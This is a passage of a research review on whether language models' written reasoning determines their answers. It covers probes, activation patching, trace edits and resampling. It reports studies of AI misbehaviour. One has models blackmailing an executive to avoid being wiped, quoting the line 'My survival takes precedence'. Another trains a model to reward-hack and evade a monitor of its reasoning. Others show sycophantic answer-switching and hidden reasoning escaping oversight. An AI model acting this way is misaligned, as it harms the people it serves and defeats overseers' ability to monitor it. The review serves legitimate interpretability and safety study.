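On some tasks, even a trained probe can't predict the answer until the reasoning is almost over. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small adapters to predict the final answer from a single activation. One of their 12 tasks, Parity, asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models wrote out their count as they went through the sequence. After Qwen3-32B had counted every digit but the last, the adapter gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.51, which is chance. After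 the last digit, this rose to 0.94. For a smaller model that Xu and colleagues had trained on these tasks, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.97.

The prompt contained the whole sequence, so a person could have worked out the answer from the start. The adapter apparently couldn't work it out, and the models probably hadn't done so either, since they answered almost at random when they had to reply without reasoning. Here the counting seems to settle the answer, as the adding does for the woman with the sum.

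On Parity, the trace's length was predictable from its first few tokens. Xu and colleagues point out that the trace gets longer with the number of digits in the question, so this predictability may not mean that the model had planned its reasoning. On another task, where the length depended on the path between two points in a network, early activations predicted it poorly.

Early answers were easier to read on questions of knowledge and common sense. Xu and colleagues call these readings a "gist", because they were right less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning. An imperfect adapter could also explain that shortfall. The readings were still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. When the adapter was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers had Qwen3-32B answer directly. With a strict threshold, this skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense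 questions and none of the Parity ones, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The method skipped the reasoning on only 2.8% of questions overall, so if the whole loss came from those questions, accuracy on them fell by only about one point.

### Solutions inside failed traces

A model can also write a trace that ends in a wrong answer even when activations from that trace can lead it to the right one. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two instruction-tuned models 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. In each patch, the researchers copied one token's activation from the reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. At least one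 patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems for LLaMA and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers tried every token of the trace at about half of the layers, so a trace of 180 tokens allowed almost 3,000 attempts. When a patch made LLaMA answer at once, the answer was right only 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than without a patch. Immediate answers were right at least once on 92.7% of the problems, probably because there were so many attempts. This high figure therefore doesn't show that the models had nearly always found the answer and sometimes failed to write it.

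Patches worked much better when they made the model write out full reasoning against its instructions, and those responses were right 62.5% of the time. Activations from the first quarter of the trace also worked better than later ones, provided the model had room to write. These early activations seem to have given the model a good start on the problem rather than a finished answer. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked, so some of the successes may come from disrupting the model's tendency to answer at once.

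A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, shows how much a researcher's knowledge of the correct answers can contribute. They sorted the activations from each trace by whether patching them in produced the correct answer. They averaged the successful ones (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) separately, then rotated the last activation of the answer-only prompt toward c⁺ − 0.5c⁻. Over 25 tasks, this raised LLaMA's accuracy without full reasoning from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with reasoning.

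Sorting the activations requires knowing the correct answer. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the successful activations are the ones that make the model say "true", and the direction may do little more than make it say that. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to predict the direction from the answer-only prompt, without the trace or the correct answer, accuracy did not change. Their experiment shows that most questions have a direction that leads to the right answer, but it does not show that the model had already chosen that answer.

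### The next name or the final answer

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Hyojung Han, Jongmin Kim and Seung-Hun Jeon tested whether a probe might be picking up the word the model is about to write. Suppose a model considers Ann, Ben and Carla in its chain of thought before answering "Ben". Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that reads "Ben" at that point may have found only the next word.

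Han and colleagues used synthetic puzzles called DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so no surface feature reveals the answer. The models wrote their reasoning as ordinary output, with thinking mode off. In correct responses, the researchers took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. In the example, this would be the token before "Ann". They trained one probe to predict M, the candidate the model was about to name, and another of the same design to predict F, its final answer.

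With K candidates, guessing F at random succeeds 1/K of the time. M is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would score 1/(K − 1), and they used this higher figure as the null for M. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its null:

Δ = [accuracy on M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on F − average of 1/K]

| Model and task | Next candidate (null) | Final answer (null) | Emission gap |
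|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

In the first row, the probe for the next candidate is almost always right, while the probe for the final answer is barely better than guessing. The last row is weaker evidence. Only 61 responses in that row met the rule about the right candidate, so the researchers also used positions where the model might already have named that candidate.

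The final answer became readable shortly before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. The drop suggests that the probe had not found a stored decision, but the model could have kept the decision in the activations of earlier tokens, which it can still attend to and this probe could not read.

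To check whether the final-answer probe was simply too weak, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's own vector to the activations and trained the probe again. On Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose from 0.221 with nothing added to 0.249 with the vector at about a thirtieth of full strength, 0.317 at a tenth and 0.975 at full strength. The probe could therefore detect even a faint signal of that kind. The model might still represent its coming answer in some other way, and Han and colleagues don't claim that the information is absent.

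The result applies only to traces in which the model produces a wrong candidate before the right one. A model may be less settled in these traces than in ones where it goes straight to its answer.

### Where the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This time they used an attention probe, as Boppana and colleagues had. They looked at every position where the model would mention an option letter within the next 64 tokens and the first letter it mentioned differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 0.230, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628.

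These two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing. But the probe could clearly read the final answer, even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. If the probe had predicted only where sound reasoning would end, it should have favored the correct answer. But the probe could have learned to recognize questions with a tempting wrong option, so this result doesn't rule out that it was predicting the answer from the question.

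Han and colleagues can't say what reversed the order, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the experiments. They tried to test both Qwen models on both tasks with the same method, but the next-candidate probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was again easier to read at one of the two layers they tested, so the difference may lie in the task or the method rather than the model. All four models they studied had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that neither pattern is general, and that even the strong probe results on MMLU don't show when the model committed to its answer.

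### What would identify a decision

If a model has settled on an answer, that answer should stay the same as its reasoning continues. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on addition with three successive training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Dalton forced an answer after each step of a trace and counted the model as committed once all remaining forced answers were correct. The models could often give the right total before any reasoning, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces had a stably correct answer, across all combinations of the stage that wrote the trace and the stage that read it.

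Some of this instability may come from the interruption, as Dalton recognizes. A model that has just worked out the tens column may give a partial result when forced to answer, even if it still has enough information to compute the total. A stable answer isn't necessarily a decision either, because 204 and 443 stay available to the model throughout the trace, and a strong probe could derive 647 from them at any point.

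A decision should also withstand some contrary considerations, though not all, since a verdict that no reason could change would fail the rational condition. Someone who has settled a question needs a better reason to reopen it than someone who is only leaning. A researcher could test for this by inserting a weak objection, such as a remark that a friend got 637, or a strong one, such as a real mistake in a column, early or late in the trace. If the weak objection changed the answer only when inserted early, while the strong one changed it at both points, the model would have settled something in between. By this standard, many of the anachronism answers that Cox and colleagues read before the reasoning look like leanings, because a misleading argument overturned more than half of them.

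The third sign of a decision is that it controls what the model does next. Dalton's probes could read whether a column of the sum received a carried 1. But when Dalton replaced the part of the activations that seemed to hold the carry with the same part from a problem with the opposite carry, the final model gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of cases. Copying whole activations at eight tokens never produced the predicted answer. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place, but the results illustrate that a researcher can read information from a model's activations without being able to use it to control the answer.

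Han and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B toward another candidate at the point where it gives its answer. None of 400 answers changed. Because the method failed even at that point, they draw no conclusion from it. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The 70% is unsurprising, because an activation just before a name has to encode that name. The 0.5% suggests that the next name had little influence on the final answer, although the researchers did not design the test to rule out a small effect.

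Information inside a model can control its answer without being a decision, because the model's record of the question also controls the answer. If a model were adding 204 and 443 and a researcher changed its stored 443 to 543, it would answer 747, but the researcher would have changed the question. If the researcher changed only the decision, the model should still be able to repeat the question as 204 + 443, but it should answer 747 and use that total in whatever it does next. Esakkiraja and colleagues' baby Shark example comes close to this, since the steered model still described its tool correctly, but they kept steering the model while it wrote.

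## Whether the written steps determine the answer

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the trace is to change the trace. Most researchers who do this use versions of four edits that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The paper's main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models, and its traces averaged four sentences.

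"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" altered a model's reasoning traces in four ways. The truncation test cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and forced an answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In the paraphrase test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace. The filler test replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

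In one question, 30% of an invented people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find what percentage of the people have at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered trace to a wrong answer even though the question still gave the correct figure and 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

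The last two columns below measure how much the answers depended on the trace. Each value is an area over a curve, which is 0 if the answer stays the same wherever the researchers edit the trace and grows as more edits change the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Truncation | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
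| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A trace can influence an answer without improving it. Answers on LogiQA depended on the trace more than answers on any other task except AQuA did, yet the trace barely raised LogiQA accuracy. On HellaSwag, the trace made the answers worse.

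Dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing the trace barely changed accuracy. For this model, then, the content of the trace mattered more than its exact wording. This counts against the idea that the model only needs to write some text before answering, whatever the text says, though nobody had trained the model to make use of dots.

Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of eight tasks. They suspect that larger models can more often answer confidently without the trace. Researchers still use the four edits. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them across languages and concludes that answers depend more on the trace in languages with fewer resources.

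### When two causes are each enough

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) turns the filler test into a score. A trace scores 1 if replacing it with three dots changes the answer. Otherwise, it scores 0 and counts as unfaithful. But a trace that scores 0 can still have been enough to produce the answer.

Suppose a model leans toward C on the powerhouse question before it writes anything, and its trace also argues for C. Either would be enough by itself. With neither, the model guesses among the four options. The chance of answering C is then:

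| | Trace for C | No trace |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward C | 100% | 100% |
| No leaning | 100% | 25% |

Removing only the trace or only the model's leaning does not change the answer, so each is sufficient for the answer and neither is necessary. A researcher who ran just one of these tests, either replacing the trace with dots or erasing the leaning, would wrongly conclude that whatever was removed plays no role in the answer.

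Mediation is a separate question about how much of the leaning's influence on the answer goes through the trace. Suppose the leaning also made the model argue for C. If the researcher starts from the top left of the table, where the leaning and the trace are both present, removing either one alone has no effect, so the direct route and the written route each seem to contribute nothing. If the researcher starts from the bottom right, where both are absent, adding either one raises the chance of C by 75 percentage points, so each route seems to account for the whole effect. The trace's share therefore has no single value here, because it depends on the starting point.

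A better test of the causal condition is to replace the trace with one that argues for B, much as Cox and colleagues inserted wrong reasoning. But even if the model switched its answer to B, that wouldn't show whether the leaning or the trace produced C in the original run.

### Tasks that need the text

There is much less doubt that the written steps determine the answer when the model can't reach it without writing. A result that the model can carry forward only in writing has to appear in the trace in some form. According to Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that tasks requiring written reasoning are easier to monitor through the trace, and argued that the reasoning on such tasks tends to be faithful.

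*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, meaning that the traces were less useful for telling what the model was doing. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't guarantee an informative trace, since the model may not solve a hard task by writing out the steps.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to measure how much each step matters. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 examples of each task. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", deleted everything after it, and measured the model's preference for the correct answer. Their score is the percentage of that preference that the corruption removes:

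score = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

The margin is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for the strongest wrong one, scaled so that models can be compared. If corrupting a step shrinks the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the margin grows from 4 to 6, the score is −50.

On grade-school mathematics, the average scores were 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma. On PrOntoQA, a task about whether an invented creature belongs to a category, they were 21, 84 and −52. Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA questions right, but corrupting its reasoning made it favor the correct answer more strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the written reasoning distracted it. Another possible explanation is that the edit can change "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and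 the extra "no" might push the model toward "False" on questions where that is correct.

They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step where corruption does the most damage, at 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. They say later steps add little or even do harm. Their results table supports this range only loosely. The nine combinations of model and task have horizons between 63 and 100% of the chain, and only three are within the reported range. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps whose effect could decay.

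The design also favors late steps because the researchers delete whatever follows the corruption, so an error near the end is the last thing the model reads before answering. A model that just copied the latest result would therefore also have a late horizon, but it would fail the rational condition. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score at a step could mean that the model relies little on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

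### Letting the model write something else

All these edits put the model in a situation it wouldn't have reached by itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model rewrite its own trace. To test a sentence, they have the model continue the trace 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare the two sets of answers.

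Some of the new continuations begin with much the same sentence as before, so the researchers keep only those that begin with a sentence of different meaning. They measure the change in the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, Q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose that with the sentence 90% of runs answer 19 and 10% answer 20, while without it they split evenly. Then:

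D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A sentence that turned a 90/10 split into an even one would score 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. The measure isn't symmetric, and it doesn't show whether a sentence made the answers better or worse.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the answer is 19. The model began by pursuing 20, and its chance of getting the right answer fell between sentences 6 and 12. In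 sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance rose sharply.

Forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13 because at that point the model has only a plan and can't yet give the right answer. Across the traces, calculations matter most under forced answering, because that is where the answer becomes available, while under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, matter more than calculations or recalled facts. For example, once the model has decided to convert to decimal, the arithmetic usually comes out the same way.

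This complicates the idea of a commitment boundary, because the sentence where the forced answer jumps may be a calculation whose result was almost certain several sentences earlier. On these problems, the deliberation that decides the answer is often about what to try next. But the researchers deliberately chose problems on which the model's answers varied, and the method has little to measure when nearly every run ends the same way.

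### Ideas that come back

When researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same thing later, which makes an important idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an idea's ability to return its resilience. They resample the reasoning from the sentence onward and search the new continuation for a sentence that means nearly the same thing. If they find one, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until the idea no longer returns. They then measure the idea's effect using only the runs in which it never returns.

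One experiment used a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which read like the motive for the blackmail.

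These statements were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them made almost no difference, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. With only two possible outcomes, 0.003 nats would be roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of blackmail. Plans, such as emailing Kyle a threat to expose the affair, had more influence.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the model's statements about survival work more as post-hoc rationalizations than as causes. The experiment shows that the blackmail didn't depend on the model writing these statements, but they could still be true. A man who says "I'm hungry" on his way to the kitchen would have gone there without saying it, but hunger may still be why he went. A tendency toward self-preservation could likewise influence each plan whether or not the model mentions it. Macar and colleagues warn that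 their method examines only text and can't settle whether self-preservation influenced the model.

A model that writes down a plan to threaten Kyle is more likely to threaten him, which meets the commitment condition. But the plan may not count as a reason for the threat, since it largely states the decision.

The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as "But is that ethical?" Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. When they instead sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed the intended doubt, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail entirely.

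A model's state depends only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model or a researcher wrote it. The difference between handwritten and sampled insertions must therefore come from which sentences are chosen, and the sampled ones fit the surrounding text better. A model that ignores a clumsy insertion might have responded to a well-placed objection, which makes negative results from older editing experiments less convincing. Sampled sentences may not work better in every subject. On mathematics problems, the text right after the insertion was unaffected in 9% of cases with handwritten sentences and 32% with sampled ones.

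### Influences that work through the trace

Macar and colleagues used a similar method to study how a hint affects an answer when the trace doesn't mention it. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a remark that a professor favored a particular wrong option. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied longer and longer openings of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish each one.

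The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted opening got longer. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so this effect must have come through the text. It usually built up gradually, and no single sentence caused it. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to question itself. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and regard it as genuine but biased.

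The transplants suggest that an argument like the one about protein synthesis in the professor example can help cause the answer. They don't measure how much of the hint's influence bypasses the trace, because they only compare different amounts of text without the hint. They also leave the rational condition in doubt, because although the model may respond to each argument on its merits, the hint has affected which arguments it considers and how soon it stops looking for objections.

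In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. The résumés differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested race and gender. The researchers sorted the sentences in the traces into clusters and used resampling to measure how each kind changed the decision. On one résumé, writing "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it turned the model's reasoning back to interviewing rather than hiring. On another, mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a rejection but had very little effect, because the earlier text had already led to the rejection.

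A regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male applicants to which sentences appeared in the traces. This is weaker evidence of mediation than the transplants are, because the name could have made the model lean toward an interview, and that leaning could have produced both the favorable sentences and the favorable answer. The regression would then attribute the effect to the sentences even if the answer didn't depend on them.

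### Similar traces, opposite answers

If the written steps determine the answer, we might expect opposite answers to follow different steps. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this with 200 factual questions and eight models. Each model saw a document that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition, the model gave its own answer first, and a user then presented the document as a source they had found. In another, the prompt asked the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

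In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from each pair of traces and scored how similar the two were in meaning. These pairs averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that led to the same answer and 0.140 for traces about unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's traces differed reliably more when its answer changed, though some models had as few as three such pairs.

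In one pair of traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both, the model described him as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. In one trace, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and it accepted the document's claim. In the other, it noted that "politician" didn't match what it knew, and it rejected the claim.

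Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the trace displays knowledge and stays the same whatever the model decides. That seems right, but the trace could still have influenced the decision. The sentence about a second Tsutomu Seki could have decided the answer even though it hardly affects the similarity score. The two prompts also gave the model different instructions, and being told to rely on its own knowledge is a good reason to answer differently on the same facts. The study measures correlations, so it can't show which part of the text mattered.

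### When the answer departs from the trace

In Jeripity Venkata's study, traces very rarely contradicted the answer, which is the clearest failure of the commitment condition. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, a search found only one in which the model had concluded in its trace that the document was wrong.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found many more cases in which a model's answer contradicted its trace. After a model answered, they challenged it eight times with doubt, appeals to experts or the majority, and suggestions of wrong answers, but no new evidence. When asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, Qwen3-32B correctly chose C, a location between two folds at the back of the mouth. After the user asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but then answered D, "at all three sites".

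The researchers looked at the model's first switch from a right answer to a wrong one. On a set of 700 general-knowledge questions, the trace still supported the right answer in 50.7% of these switches with thinking mode on, and in 12.8% with it off. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer.

The percentage of switches in which the reasoning still favored the right answer rose mostly because thinking prevented the more ordinary failures, where the reasoning changes along with the answer. With thinking off, the model switched its answer 179 times, and the reasoning still favored the right answer in about 23 of those cases. With thinking on, it switched 67 times, and the reasoning still favored the right answer in about 34. Thinking therefore added only about 11 such contradictions, while the other switches fell from about 156 to 33.

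The contradictions are still real. Another model, GPT-4o, read 100 of these traces from two sets of questions and found the same conclusion in 86, a different one in 1, and no clear conclusion in the rest. In 84% of the contradictory cases, the option the model favored immediately after the trace was the correct one. Forced answering at that point would usually have recorded the right answer, although the model went on to give a wrong one. A model can therefore be confident of an answer at the end of its reasoning and still give a different one.

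On grade-school mathematics, the trace was still right in only 32% of the switches, but there were just 25 of them. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that a numerical answer leaves less room for a contradiction because it is the last step of the calculation. Their samples from other models are too small to show how widespread the problem is. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that reasoning and answers mostly changed together in models that handle images as well as text, with an average gap of 1.39% after one challenge and 0.77% under repeated pressure. Those figures cover all responses, so they are bound to be lower than figures for switches alone.

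Making the model follow its trace proved difficult. When the researchers detected a contradiction between the trace and the answer, they had the model write a new answer to match the trace. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the cases and did harm in 56%. They think this happened because a trace written under pressure also contains the wrong option the user has been pushing.

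### Training the trace to matter

Training can also produce contradictions between trace and answer. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty reward that accepted any negative number as correct. The model learned to write sensible-looking reasoning and then give a negative answer. On a problem about melting snowballs, it wrote that half of the smaller snowball's volume would remain, then answered −50. In that example, the training had also rewarded the model for avoiding detection by a monitor, a second model that checked its traces for cheating, but similar contradictions appeared when the researchers rewarded only the answers.

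To prevent this, they added a reward for traces that are informative about the model's output. For each question x, the model writes 16 traces. If trace z led to output o, the reward is based on:

I = ln π(o | z, x) − ln [average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the 16 traces]

Here π(o | z, x) is the probability the model gives to output o after question x and trace z. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 after the trace that produced it, but an average of 0.25 across the 16 traces. Then I = ln(0.8/0.25) = 1.16 nats. On the powerhouse question, where all the traces lead to C with about the same probability, I would be close to zero. The researchers also adjust for the length of the output and cap the reward.

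With this addition, the model never learned the trick with negative numbers. On the snowball problem, it wrote 1/2 in its trace and answered 1/2, but the correct answer was 1/5. The reward had made the answer follow from the trace without making either correct. On a programming task, the model gradually stopped writing code that passed only the tests it could see. On a task of translating mathematical statements into a formal language, cheating became less common but didn't disappear.

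The researchers also tried the method on traces that earlier training had made less informative. One model had learned to shorten its reasoning from a median of 886 tokens to 256, with no loss of accuracy, but a judge's rating of how much of the necessary reasoning the traces contained fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Training with the new reward raised this rating to 0.86, but it also raised the median length to 598 tokens.

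Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. For example, a trace might reveal which number the model will give without revealing whether the model is cheating. They add that a trace can be informative because the model needed it to solve the task, because it explains the answer after the fact, or because it contains part of the answer.

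Their measure is still closer to a test of causal dependence than the word "informative" suggests. If the question alone makes the model lean toward an answer, that leaning is the same in all 16 runs, so it can't explain why different traces predict different answers. If I is high on average, swapping one trace for another would change the answer, as the causal condition requires.

The rational condition is harder to train for in this way. Suppose a model picked one of four options at random in the first line of each trace, argued for it, and then gave it as the answer. Each trace would make its own answer nearly certain, while each option's average probability over all the traces would be about 0.25, giving I ≈ ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The model would earn a high reward for following a choice it had made for no reason.

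## How much a model can work out without writing

Written steps clearly help determine a model's answer when it can't reach that answer without them. How often this happens depends on the model's no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. This capability grew quickly in 2026, so there are more questions on which the written reasoning could accompany the answer without helping to determine it. The model may still use its written reasoning on those questions, even though it could answer them without it.

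### Computing without informative text

A model that has to answer without writing anything first still makes a full pass through its layers. Suppose it is asked what age someone born in the year of the first Moon landing turned in 2000. Lower layers could recover 1969 from the description, and higher layers could subtract it from 2000. The model would then answer 31, and 1969 would never appear in the text. Each step has to happen in a higher layer than the step it depends on, so a long enough chain of steps won't fit in one pass.

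Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, carry no information about the problem, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute. If the model has to say whether any two of ten numbers add up to 100, it could check one of the 45 pairs at each of 45 dots, then collect the results through attention. The dots let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the lower layers as a written number would. They would help much less with a long calculation in which every step starts from the previous total.

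In a 2024 paper from New York University, described in Quanta Magazine, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots hadn't raised accuracy on any task in Lanham and colleagues' experiments a year earlier, so models don't benefit from them automatically. But *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) builds on Ryan Greenblatt's earlier finding that recent models answering without reasoning do better at mathematics if the prompt includes filler tokens or repeats the problem. Repetition may help because a model processes the start of the first copy before reaching the question at the end, but can attend to the whole problem when it processes the second copy.

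A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, gets more depth by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the start of that block, often several times, before it produces a token. In the earlier example of 204 + 443, the partial result 604 formed in layer 30 of 36. If the model ran all 36 layers twice, the second pass could start with 604 already in the activations.

The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), cites a 2025 Google paper which found that, on many reasoning tasks, a model with k layers looped L times came close to the performance of an ordinary model with k × L layers. On those tasks, twelve layers looped three times would do almost as well as 36 separate layers.

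In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, according to Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called the reports "architecture rumors". He doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter traces, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of his article with an introduction. He thinks stronger models need to write less because they make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less.

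The same introduction reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice that of GPT-4. Even a short reasoning trace adds much more depth than that.

### Measuring the capability in human minutes

To measure no-CoT capability, researchers make a model answer without reasoning and compare its results with how long people take. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's results:

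P(success) = σ(b · log₂(h/t))

Here, t is how long a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in the tool-call probes. If h is 3 minutes and b is 0.5, the model succeeds on 50% of three-minute tasks and 27% of twelve-minute tasks.

Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics and that horizons were doubling every nine months. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues used 43 benchmarks from different domains. They estimated a horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of about a year since 2019, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. For many tasks, they had Claude estimate how long a person would take. When they used only tasks with measured human times, the upper end of the interval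 rose to 1,883 days.

In November 2026, OpenAI connected this capability to how well a model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor would have a lower one. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture.

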